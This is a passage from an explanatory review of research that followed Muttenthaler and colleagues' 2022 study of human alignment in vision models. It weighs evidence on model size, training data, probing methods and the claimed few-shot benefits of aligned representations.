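# Responses to Lukas Muttenthaler's finding that larger vision models are not more human-aligned

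## What the 2022 study measured and what it claimed

A computer vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. Similar images should get similar lists, so comparing two lists gives a measure of how alike the images are. Psychologists have collected millions of human judgments about image similarity. In this line of research, "human alignment" means how closely the similarities in a model's representations match the similarities people report, not whether the model shares human values.

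In November 2022 Lukas Muttenthaler, then a doctoral student at Technische Universität Berlin, posted the paper *Human alignment of neural network representations*, written with his Berlin colleagues Jonas Dippel, Lorenz Linhardt and Robert Vandermeulen and with Simon Kornblith of Google Brain. They compared more than seventy ready-made vision models with human similarity judgments and found that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on its human alignment. The training data and the training objective (the quantity a model is trained to improve, such as classification accuracy) mattered much more. The paper appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

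This result was surprising because larger vision models usually classify images better, and better classifiers usually do better on new tasks. Other researchers have since asked whether size really makes so little difference, and whether human alignment makes models more robust or better at learning from few examples. The answers depend a good deal on what researchers measure, so the 2022 measurements need some detail.

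### The odd-one-out task

The main data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Martin Hebart and colleagues, who built it, showed online workers three images, each from a different category, and asked which was most different from the other two. They gathered 1.46 million answers from 5,301 workers. Choosing the odd one out also identifies the most similar pair, so people don't have to rate similarity on a numerical scale that they might each interpret differently.

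The answer is obvious for some triplets (cat, dog, candelabra) but not for others (knife, table, candelabra). To measure how much people disagree, Hebart's team collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. From these they estimated the noise ceiling, the highest rate at which any predictor could match people's answers, at 67.22%, give or take about one point. Random guessing would match one third of answers, so the usable range is only about 34 points wide, and a seven-point gap between two models covers a fifth of it.

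Muttenthaler and colleagues determined a model's answer using cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two representations divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a model's representations give similarities of 0.6 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.4 for dog and candelabra. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the model's odd one out is the candelabra. If the person also picked the candelabra, the model's answer counts as correct. The model's zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is the share of all triplets for which its choice matches the person's. "Zero-shot" means that the representations have not yet been adjusted to human answers.

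Only the order of the three similarities counts here. For the next step the team needed probabilities, and they used the softmax, which exponentiates each similarity and divides by the sum. With cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the closest pair gets

e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.3 + e^0.4) = 1.82 / 4.66 ≈ 0.39,

and the other two pairs get about 0.29 and 0.32. The candelabra is clearly the odd one out by rank, yet the probability is not far above chance.

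### The linear probe

A representation may contain the information people rely on but give it the wrong weight. For example, a classifier has to separate dozens of dog breeds, and the numbers that do this help little in comparing a dog with a candelabra. To measure how much reweighting would help, the team fitted a linear probe, a single square matrix that multiplies every representation. They chose the matrix that made the human answers most probable under the softmax, with a penalty on large entries. The similarities here are inner products rather than cosines, so the matrix can also scale them up. If it turned the three similarities above into 6, 3 and 4, the probability of the cat–dog pair would rise from 0.39 to 0.84.

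A probe with that much freedom could memorise particular objects, so the team divided the objects, not just the triplets, into two groups. They fitted the probe on triplets containing only objects from the first group, tested it on triplets containing only objects from the second, and discarded any triplet that mixed the two. That left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

Probing can reverse the order of two models. One version of CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions, has a zero-shot accuracy of 46.7%, lower than the 50.5% of AlexNet, a much older and simpler network. After probing, CLIP reaches 60.6% and AlexNet 53.8%. CLIP's representation evidently contained more of the information people use to judge similarity, but not in a form that raw cosine similarity could measure.

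The team checked their results on two smaller datasets in which people had arranged images on a screen so that the distances reflected similarity. One had 118 images and the other 144, with 20 participants each. They measured agreement as the rank correlation between the model's pairwise similarities and the human ones. The probe fitted on THINGS improved the match on both datasets without refitting, which is good evidence that it captured more than the quirks of the triplet task.

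### Evidence on accuracy, objective and size

The study first compared models' odd-one-out accuracy with their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. Across all models, the correlation was r = 0.099 zero-shot and 0.222 after probing, and the latter accounts for only about 5% of the variance. The team also built a control task from CIFAR-100, another labelled image collection, with two images in each triplet from one broad class and the third from another. Accuracy on this task had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, so the triplet format does not explain why better classifiers were hardly better at matching human choices.

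To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture, the team used two sets of networks from Kornblith's earlier work. The first set consisted of ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer design, trained with different objectives. One trained with label smoothing, which teaches the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right class, had a zero-shot accuracy of 45.8%. Another trained with a cosine softmax, which scores classes by cosine similarity, had 52.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were nearly identical, at 77.6% and 77.9%. The second set consisted of 16 networks with different architectures but the same objective. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.7% to 80.8%, but after probing their odd-one-out accuracies were all between 55.0% and 56.1%.

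Networks trained without labels showed a similar pattern. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are ResNet-50s trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls together two altered copies of one image and pushes different images apart. They scored 47.3% and 47.9% zero-shot. Barlow Twins and SwAV, whose objectives don't push different images apart, scored about 42%, although both do better than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 on ImageNet.

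The effect of the objective shrinks after probing. Most of the ResNet-50s trained with different objectives then score between 54% and 57%, though one trained on squared error reaches only 49.9%. This suggests that the objective affects, among other things, how a representation weights its information, and that a linear map can partly correct that weighting.

The team plotted odd-one-out accuracy against parameter count in several families of ImageNet models and saw no relationship. Comparisons are only fair within a family, since the families came from different sources and used different training recipes. The probing accuracies below come from the study's list of models.

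| Models, from smaller to larger | Training data | Probing odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 101, 152 (Kornblith's recipe) | ImageNet | 56.1%, 56.0%, 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, 101, 152 (another source) | ImageNet | 53.7%, 52.1%, 50.7% |
| EfficientNet B0, B2, B4, B7 | ImageNet | 50.8%, 49.3%, 50.7%, 52.4% |
| CLIP ResNets (five sizes) | Images with captions | 59.9%, 60.2%, 60.4%, 60.9%, 61.1% |

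As model size increases, accuracy in the ImageNet families stays flat, falls, or varies without a clear trend. Only the CLIP networks improve with every increase in size, and their total gain is little more than one point.

### Evidence on data

Training data made a larger difference. The best models after probing were the image/text models (CLIP and two Google systems, ALIGN and BASIC) and a very large network Google trained on JFT-3B, its private collection of about three billion labelled images. They reached roughly 60 to 61.5%, compared with at most about 57% for models trained on ImageNet alone. The advantage was less consistent in zero-shot tests, as the CLIP example shows.

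More data did not help in every case. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, raised one mid-sized vision transformer's score after probing from 50.5% to 56.5%, but a larger transformer stayed at about 51%. Models trained on EcoSet, an image collection designed to bring networks closer to human perception, were less aligned than the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

The team also compared the models with VICE, a method that Muttenthaler had developed earlier with Hebart and others. VICE describes each object by a short list of numbers estimated directly from people's odd-one-out answers, and it reaches about 64% accuracy. It is not a vision model and can only predict answers about images that appeared in its training triplets, whereas the probed models faced new objects, so the comparison somewhat favours VICE. Still, its score shows that the image/text models had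 not reached the noise ceiling.

The team also used VICE's 45 dimensions to locate the gap, sorting triplets by the concept that seemed to decide them. Models represented food and animals well but did badly on sports-related and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. Even where people's answers were highly consistent, ImageNet models got 10 to 30% of triplets wrong zero-shot, so ambiguous triplets don't explain the gap away. The image/text and JFT models made almost no errors on these consistent triplets.

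### What the authors claimed, and how firmly

The broadest claim is in the abstract: "model scale and architecture have essentially no effect" on alignment. The conclusions in the body of the paper are narrower and apply to ImageNet models. Controlled comparisons showed that making those models wider or deeper did not bring their representations closer to people's. The paper has no comparable experiment that trained small and large models on billions of captioned images while holding everything else fixed.

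Muttenthaler and colleagues claimed that larger and more diverse training sets, unlike larger models, did improve alignment. They suspected that still more data would not close the remaining gap, because the image/text models had trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images and were about equally aligned. This is weak evidence for a forecast, since there were few such models and they differed in many other ways. They suggested that large improvements might need additional forms of supervision while the representation itself is being trained.

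This distinction is easy to lose because "scaling" can mean more parameters or more data. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute the university authors belonged to, used the heading "Scaling is not all you need" in *Do computers and humans "see" alike?*, its account of the paper. The text under that heading is more precise and refers to the size of models.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* names two limitations. It used ready-made models, which other people had trained with various objectives and regularisation methods, and the controlled subsets only partly make up for that. It also tried only linear transformations, so a simple non-linear one might uncover more agreement. The paper says the benefits of alignment "may extend" to transfer and retrieval tasks, but it did not test this.

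### Who took up the result

Much of the later work comes from people with ties to the original team, which matters when counting independent confirmations. The team itself made the first attempt to improve models with the same human judgments (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023). That paper's authors included all five from the 2022 study, plus Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, who are acknowledged in the 2022 paper for their comments.

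Phillip Isola's group at MIT made a second attempt. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), including Muttenthaler and Kornblith, fine-tuned models on a different set of human judgments. They cite the 2022 finding about objective, data and size in their introduction as established background and do not retest it.

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton were less closely connected to Muttenthaler's study. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), they studied what alignment is good for, using 491 models and human judgments that did not come from THINGS. They thank Muttenthaler for discussions that helped shape some of their ideas. Sucholutsky and Muttenthaler later shared first authorship of a survey of the field, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2025), with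 Griffiths, Kornblith and Hebart among the co-authors.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), the group with the fewest ties to the 2022 paper, report a contrary result on model size in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. The two papers share no authors and use different tasks, but their materials are not independent. Demircan's group used THINGS images and built their learning tasks on object dimensions that Hebart's team had derived from odd-one-out judgments.

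## Does model size matter after all?

Demircan and colleagues challenge the 2022 result on size most directly. They found that larger models matched people's choices better. Their participants learned a hidden rule from a series of photographs rather than judging similarity, and the team tested which models' representations best predicted people's choices as they learned.

### Two learning tasks

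In the category-learning task, 91 people each saw 120 photographs from THINGS, one at a time, and gave each to one of two dinosaurs that liked different gifts. After each choice, they learned whether it was correct. For each participant, the correct choice depended on one property of the object, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related it was. In the reward-learning task, 82 people each made 60 choices between pairs of photographs, and after each choice they saw how many points both were worth. The points depended on one of the same three properties. No photograph appeared twice, so memorising answers did not help.

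The models learned from the same examples in the same order as the participants. For each trial, the team fitted a linear predictor of the correct categories or rewards, using a model's representations of the photographs the participant had already seen. They applied it to the next photograph, then used a second regression to measure how well the predictions matched the participant's choices. They scored the match with McFadden's R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's negative log likelihood to that of random guessing. A score of zero means the model predicts no better than chance.

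The team tested 86 networks this way. To analyze the effect of size, they pooled the two tasks and left out the language models, which had received only the objects' names. A model's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with its number of parameters and 0.52 with its number of training images.

Demircan and colleagues suspect that size mattered because their tasks demand more of people than similarity judgments do. They may be right, but differences in training data could also explain the result. Their correlation pools models from different families, whereas the 2022 study compared sizes within families. CLIP models took the top seven places in category learning and the top six in reward learning, and they had also trained on the largest datasets, between 400 million and two billion images. If bigger models tended to have more training data, the correlation with size will partly reflect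 the data.

The team did control for training data in one comparison, using networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million captioned images. Some were trained with the CLIP objective, some with the SimCLR objective, which uses no captions, and some with both. At equal model size, the CLIP networks always predicted people's choices better than the SimCLR networks, and the networks trained with both objectives did best. So CLIP's advantage probably does not come from its data alone, although the authors point out that a caption may carry more information than a second copy of the image. This comparison tests the objective, and the team drew no conclusion about model size from it.

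The score may also favour large models. People learned the rules quickly, so any model that learns them quickly will agree with people on most trials. A large network that separates metal objects cleanly from the rest can score well even if its similarities between objects are, overall, no closer to people's than a small network's are. This can't be the whole explanation, because 16 models, 14 of them CLIP models, predicted people's category choices better than the features that had defined the rule, which means they also matched some of people's mistakes.

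Scores on the learning tasks correlated only moderately with zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy (0.54) and probing accuracy (0.61), even though the tasks share much of their material. The correlation with an unrelated set of similarity ratings was only 0.35. Size could well help a model predict how people learn without making its similarities more like theirs.

### Similarity judgments within model families

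Evidence on similarity judgments since 2022 is mixed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared ImageNet classifiers with people's ratings of how alike two images are, and looked for effects of model design. Deeper ResNets were better aligned, contrary to what Muttenthaler's team found in 2022, but deeper versions of ResNet-RS, an updated design with a newer training recipe, were not. Larger Swin Transformers, which process an image in small windows, were also better aligned.

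Sucholutsky and Griffiths summarised the pattern by saying that greater size tends to improve alignment, few-shot learning, or both. This is a weak generalisation, because an improvement in either would support it. The observations come from ready-made models, and the researchers found more support for an effect of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

In *The challenge of representation learning*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023) independently reached much the same conclusion as the 2022 study. They tested 26 image classifiers with between 1.2 million and 144 million parameters. They compared the models with people's ratings of similarity and typicality, and with response times, since people take longer to tell similar images apart. GoogLeNet, a 2015 model with only seven million parameters, did best overall. Its similarities had a rank correlation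 of 0.77 with people's ratings of image pairs. Some networks with around 100 million parameters also did well, and there was no clear connection between size and fit. The researchers scored each network by its best-fitting layer, so their result does not depend on the common choice of a layer near the output.

In one family of vision transformers, trained on ImageNet labels, the smallest model is the most human-aligned. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports zero-shot accuracies on THINGS of 39.3% for the small model and 34.9% and 34.8% for the base and large models, which are barely above chance. A linear transformation fitted to human answers raised the scores to 50.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%, leaving the order unchanged.

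### Recognition, brain activity and image distortion

Ready-made models usually differ in more than size. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) instead trained over 600 image classifiers, varying model size and the amount of training data independently. They measured how closely the models matched brain activity recorded by electrodes in four areas of the macaque visual cortex. They also compared recognition behaviour, testing across 240 images whether each model confused the same objects that primates confuse. Neither measure uses similarity judgments.

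Agreement on recognition kept improving with scale, while agreement with brain activity levelled off. The curves they fitted are

recognition behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

brain activity: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where S is the agreement score, with a maximum of 1, and C is training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. As compute grows, the second term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the first curve approaches perfect agreement and the second approaches 0.48. The approach to perfect agreement is extremely slow. With an exponent of −0.06, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute, so perfect agreement is an extrapolation far beyond anything the authors trained.

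Compute here combines model size and data, and data contributed more. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is to double the model's size and train on five times as many images. They estimated that alignment would level off at 0.44 when they enlarged only the model, and at 0.48 for ImageNet and 0.50 for EcoSet when they enlarged only the dataset. These results agree with the 2022 study about the importance of data, but they also show a modest effect of size alone.

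In a follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the brain comparison to eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in macaques and from three methods of measuring human brain activity. Four of the sets come from people looking at THINGS images. They again found that alignment rises and then saturates, and that adding parameters helps less than adding data and stops helping sooner. Different architectures also reach similar levels of alignment once training is large enough, and differ most when data is scarce.

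The cleanest test of size alone comes from Meta. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They used the same 1.7 billion images, settings and number of training steps for all four. They then fitted linear maps from each model's representations to the brain activity of eight people viewing natural scenes in an MRI scanner, and measured how well the maps predicted activity for new images.

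| DINOv3 model | Parameters | Average correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The effect of size is consistent and statistically significant, but small. A fiftyfold increase in parameters raises the correlation by 0.011, and each step up in size adds less than the one before. The averages are low partly because they cover a large area of cortex. The improvement was greatest in higher-level regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, rather than in early visual areas. The paper also gives an average of 0.09 for a model with seven billion parameters, but that model trained for longer and was not part of the same comparison, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

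This experiment can't refute the 2022 claim because its outcome was brain activity, and a region's activity may reflect many features of an image that people ignore when they decide which of three objects is the odd one out. Repeating the experiment with odd-one-out judgments as the outcome would address the claim directly.

For low-level perception, by contrast, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found that larger vision transformers agreed less with people. The study used 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and compared people's ratings of the damage with how far each distortion moved a transformer's representation. Raising the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images shown stayed the same, and showing the same images more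 often reduced agreement.

One plausible reason is that a classifier must label a sharp photograph of a dog and a noisy one the same way, so good training teaches it to ignore differences that people can easily see. Stronger data augmentation, which deliberately alters the training images, also lowered agreement in this study. These ratings measure the visible quality of a single picture, so they provide little evidence about the similarity between different objects, such as a dog and a cat.

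### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models take images as well as text, and many have billions of parameters. Researchers can ask them the odd-one-out question directly. This measures the model's answer rather than its representation, so the scores are not strictly comparable with zero-shot or probing accuracy.

In their 2024 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a new set of human judgments called Levels. Levels has three kinds of triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show objects from three categories, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority. The table shows the share of correct answers, with all vision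 models in their original state.

| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, small | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| Vision transformer, base | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| Vision transformer, large | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv1, base | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2, base | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
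| Agreement among people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Gemini 2.0 Flash on all three tasks, but the two come from different generations and differ in much more than size. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best coarse-grained score in the table, but on fine-grained triplets it does slightly worse than DINOv1, an early model with fewer than 100 million parameters. The three classifiers listed at the top of the table repeat the pattern from THINGS, with the smallest ahead on coarse and fine distinctions. The largest comes first only on class boundaries, the task closest to what classifiers are trained for.

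*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026) allows a closer comparison of model sizes. E, Du and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model from China, on about 454,000 THINGS triplets. They asked each version either to answer at once or to reason step by step first.

| Qwen3-VL version | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
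| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.1% | 55.4% |

E and colleagues conclude that larger models are closer to human judgments before any tuning. Their figures only partly support this. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest model is ahead, but the middle one is behind the smallest. With immediate answers, the order reverses completely. The margins of error are about 0.3 points, so chance does not explain these differences. The largest model also differs in design. It is a mixture of experts, which uses only about three billion of its parameters for any one piece of text or image.

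The prompt affected scores more than model size did. Reasoning added about 12 points to the scores of the two smaller models and 18 to the largest. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 56.6% with only seven billion parameters, although it was tested on a sixth of the triplets. All of these scores are well below the noise ceiling, which E and colleagues put at 68.7%. Very large models may match people better when they have time to reason, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

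### How a fitted transformation can pick the wrong model

Many of these results depend on a linear map that researchers fit before comparing a model with people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the model that fits best after this step is really the most similar to people. Nobody knows the right answer for human data, so they built a simulation in which they knew it.

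Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS answers, much as the 2022 team had done. They also adjusted how random each model's choices were, until the choices varied about as much as people's. They then used one model in place of the human participants to generate artificial answers, fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch, and checked which model best predicted answers they had held back. If the method works, the model that produced the answers should predict them best.

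Even with 4.2 million artificial answers for fitting, the right model ranked first less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, it ranked first less than half the time. The errors were systematic, and one CLIP network repeatedly ranked first when it should not have.

The linear transformation can change the distances between images substantially, because a representation with 2,000 numbers needs a matrix with four million entries. The raw similarities of the classifier EfficientNet-B7 are far from people's, so fitting them to human answers changes them a lot, bringing them towards a pattern that CLIP already comes close to without any fitting. When this transformed EfficientNet produces the artificial answers, the original EfficientNet needs the same large change again, and it has to be learned from limited and noisy data. CLIP needs only a small correction, so it can end up predicting the transformed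 EfficientNet's answers better than the original EfficientNet does.

The simulations support this account. The hardest models to identify from their own answers were those that the transformation had changed most and those whose transformed representations varied along many dimensions. Giving every model a matrix of the same size did not make identification easier, so the cause isn't simply that some models have more entries to adjust.

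For the 2022 study, the objection weakens any ranking of probed models with close scores, such as the image/text models and the network trained on JFT-3B. It also makes probing scores less informative about causes. In a larger set of 30 models, Avitan and Golan found that the winning model had the right kind of training objective (labels, images alone, or images with text) in 73.7% of cases and the right kind of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%. Since a flexible fit tends to make models look more alike, small and large ResNets could differ despite their nearly identical probing scores.

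The objection does not apply to the zero-shot scores, which involve no fitting and which also supported the 2022 conclusions. Avitan and Golan found that less flexible comparisons identified the right model more reliably but predicted human answers less well. In the 2022 data, the training objective affected zero-shot scores more than probed scores, so a flexible fit can hardly have created that effect. The finding that the probe can predict answers about new objects also stands, because it concerns prediction, not which model is most like a person. Still, zero-shot scores can penalise a model for how it weights its information, which is why the 2022 team tried probing.

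The studies that found an effect of size need the same caution. Demircan's group fitted linear predictors to every model, and the brain studies fitted linear maps to recordings. Avitan and Golan say their simulations can't show how serious the problem is for brain data, which has a very different structure from single choices. But Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the map to more recordings improved brain alignment more than using larger models or more training images did. A model's brain score therefore depends heavily on how much data is used for the fitting, as well as on the model.

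## Do more human-aligned models learn and generalise better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths investigated whether human alignment has practical benefits, which the 2022 study had not tested, using a mathematical argument and data on 491 existing models. They concluded that the most human-aligned models are better at few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples) and at handling unusual images. They also concluded that models with very low alignment do better than models in the middle, so performance plotted against alignment forms a U. The advantage of the most aligned models appears throughout their data, but the evidence for the U-shape is weaker.

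### Learning as communication

In the argument, a teacher and a student know the same objects but may represent them differently. The teacher sees a new object, say a zebra, and can describe it only by answering questions such as "is it closer to the horse or to the sofa?" Each answer lets the student rule out some places where the zebra could belong. If the two agree on every comparison, the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to d log n, where n is the number of objects they both know and d is the number of dimensions along which objects vary.

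Now suppose that the student's representation reverses a fraction e of the comparisons. The teacher's zebra is closer to the horse, the student's would be closer to the sofa, and the answer misleads. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this as a noisy line that flips each answer at random with probability e. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, the usable information in each answer, as

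capacity = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

Dividing the original number of answers by the capacity gives the number the student now needs.

| Share of comparisons reversed (e) | Usable information per answer | Answers needed, compared with perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times as many |
| 0.3 | 0.12 bits | 8.4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | No number is enough |
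| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times as many |

When the error rate e is 0.5, the answers are no better than coin flips. When e is 0.9, a student who knows this can reverse every answer and be right nine times out of ten. Very low agreement is therefore as useful as very high agreement. Category labels can be translated into comparisons of this kind, so a model with very low agreement should need as few labelled examples as one with very high agreement.

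The theory also predicts a U-shape for domain shift, a change in image style such as from photographs to drawings. But it predicts that robustness to adversarial examples, which the paper defines as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most, simply rises with agreement.

An experiment with human students supports part of this account, the claim that agreement helps communication. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from simulated teachers. Students generally did better when the teacher's representation was closer to their own, and high alignment could make up for a teacher's mistakes. They did about as well with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with one whose error rate was 40% and alignment was 0.8. The pattern was less clear for some arrangements of categories, where many students seemed to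 follow their own strategies. The experiment provides little evidence about students who disagree with their teacher most of the time.

### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths took their models from a public library of image classifiers. They measured alignment using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, covering six sets of images. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes these judgments and lists the sets as animals, automobiles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixed set.

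They scored each model in three ways. The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the model's similarities with people's, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. Triplet agreement, the quantity in the theory, is the share of comparisons on which the model and people give the same answer. Each comparison has two possible answers, so chance is one half, compared with one third in the odd-one-out task. Spearman and triplet scores were nearly interchangeable, correlating at 0.992, while Pearson and triplet scores correlated at 0.824.

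To test few-shot learning, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' representations of between one and 80 labelled images from each CIFAR-100 category. They measured robustness on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A contains natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs chosen because models misclassify them.

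The table shows average accuracy for three groups of five models, chosen first by Pearson correlation and then by triplet agreement.

| Test and alignment measure | Five most aligned | Five closest to the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, Pearson | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| ImageNet-A, triplets | 44.56% | 18.35% | 29.99% |
| ImageNet-R, Pearson | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
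| ImageNet-R, triplets | 54.27% | 41.80% | 50.16% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, Pearson | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, triplets | 40.31% | 29.85% | 37.04% |

The most aligned group always scores highest and the middle group always scores lowest. The few-shot results on CIFAR-100 have the same order. But each group is only about one percent of the models, and the relationship is much weaker across all 491. After correcting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between alignment and ImageNet-A accuracy was 0.277 when alignment was measured by Pearson correlation and 0.203 when measured by triplets, so alignment accounts for roughly 4 to 8% of the remaining variance. The correlations were between 0.089 and 0.158 for ImageNet-R, and between 0.073 and 0.122 for ImageNet-Sketch, where the lowest was not statistically significant. The correlations with few-shot learning were also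 weak, and they shrank as the number of examples grew.

The effect was weaker in few-shot tests on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits than on CIFAR-100. These pictures look little like the photographs the models had trained on, and ImageNet accuracy also predicted few-shot performance on them poorly. Its correlation with one-shot learning was 0.68 on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset to CIFAR-100 with fewer classes, but only 0.10 on clothing and 0.07 on digits.

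### How well the U-shape fits the theory

In the theory, the bottom of the U lies where a model and people agree on half of all comparisons. To test for this U, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far each model's alignment was from the average of the 491 models, squared that distance, and correlated the result with performance. That average matches the bottom of the theoretical U only if the average model agrees with people about half the time, which would make it no better than chance.

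It seems unlikely that any model's triplet agreement fell below one half, but this remains unverified because the paper doesn't give figures for individual models. Such a model would have to disagree with human judgments more often than not, for example by placing a zebra closer to a sofa than to a horse. Even the least aligned vision transformers in the 2024 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues scored slightly above chance on THINGS. If all 491 models were above one half, the theorem predicts a curve that only rises, and the good results of the least aligned models would count against that prediction.

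An appendix mentions older models with "alignment near 0.5", but it doesn't name the measure. If 0.5 is a correlation, it has no special significance in the theory. For roughly normally distributed similarities, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to agreement on about two thirds of comparisons, which is well above the level of agreement at the predicted minimum.

It is also unclear how a model would benefit from very low agreement. The theoretical student reverses the teacher's answers because it knows that most of them are wrong. A classifier given one image of each category cannot detect this. If its representation placed images of the same category far apart, it would probably just make mistakes.

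The statistical test can also suggest a U where none exists. A curve that is almost flat at first and then rises steeply will correlate with squared distance from the average, even though it never falls. *Two Lines*, an article in a psychology methods journal, similarly criticises testing for U-shapes by fitting a quadratic curve, which can classify even a logarithm as U-shaped. It recommends fitting one line to the low values and another to the high values, then checking that their slopes have opposite signs. The group averages do suggest a real dip, since the least aligned models beat the middle ones on every test. But each group has five models, so a few closely related ones could produce the dip.

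The dip may have causes that don't involve communication. ImageNet accuracy has a weak U-shaped relationship with alignment, and it correlates with accuracy on the three robustness tests at between 0.81 and 0.86. The group averages are not corrected for ImageNet accuracy, so the middle models may do badly partly because they are worse classifiers in general.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs and deleting every one that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained, and the team eventually kept 80. Any model that resembles a ResNet-50 will therefore tend to score badly. The 491 models include dozens of ResNets and close variants, and if these cluster around average alignment, the middle group's 10.26% is partly a result of how the test was made. This can't explain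 the whole dip, because other kinds of network also struggle with these photographs, and a much shallower dip appears on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### What "sufficient but not necessary" would require

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data and generalising well. A few models that perform well with low alignment are enough to show that high alignment isn't necessary, and the five least aligned models comfortably beat the middle group.

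Sufficiency is a stronger claim, and if it means that making a model more aligned would make it more robust, comparing existing models can't establish it. Whatever made some models more aligned may also have made them more robust. All 491 models had trained on ImageNet, but some had first trained on much larger collections, including hundreds of millions of Instagram photographs. The 2022 study had already linked larger and more varied training data to higher alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues found that more training data improved performance on ImageNet-A slightly, and that better architectures improved it more. Either could raise a model's score whether or not its similarity judgments became more like people's. Correcting for ImageNet accuracy removes only the part of these advantages that shows up on ordinary test images.

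With correlations this low, many well-aligned models could still have mediocre results, so "sufficient" is too strong even as a description of existing models.

The same caution applies to the paper's practical advice. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that raising a model's alignment could harm its performance if it ends up in the middle of the range, and suggest that avoiding alignment altogether may sometimes be better. But their data compare different models, so the U doesn't show what happens to a single model as its alignment changes. Their other reservation, which doesn't depend on the U, is that people's sense of similarity may be the wrong guide in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a model would do better to reflect the physical laws involved.

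### Unusual photographs and deliberate attacks

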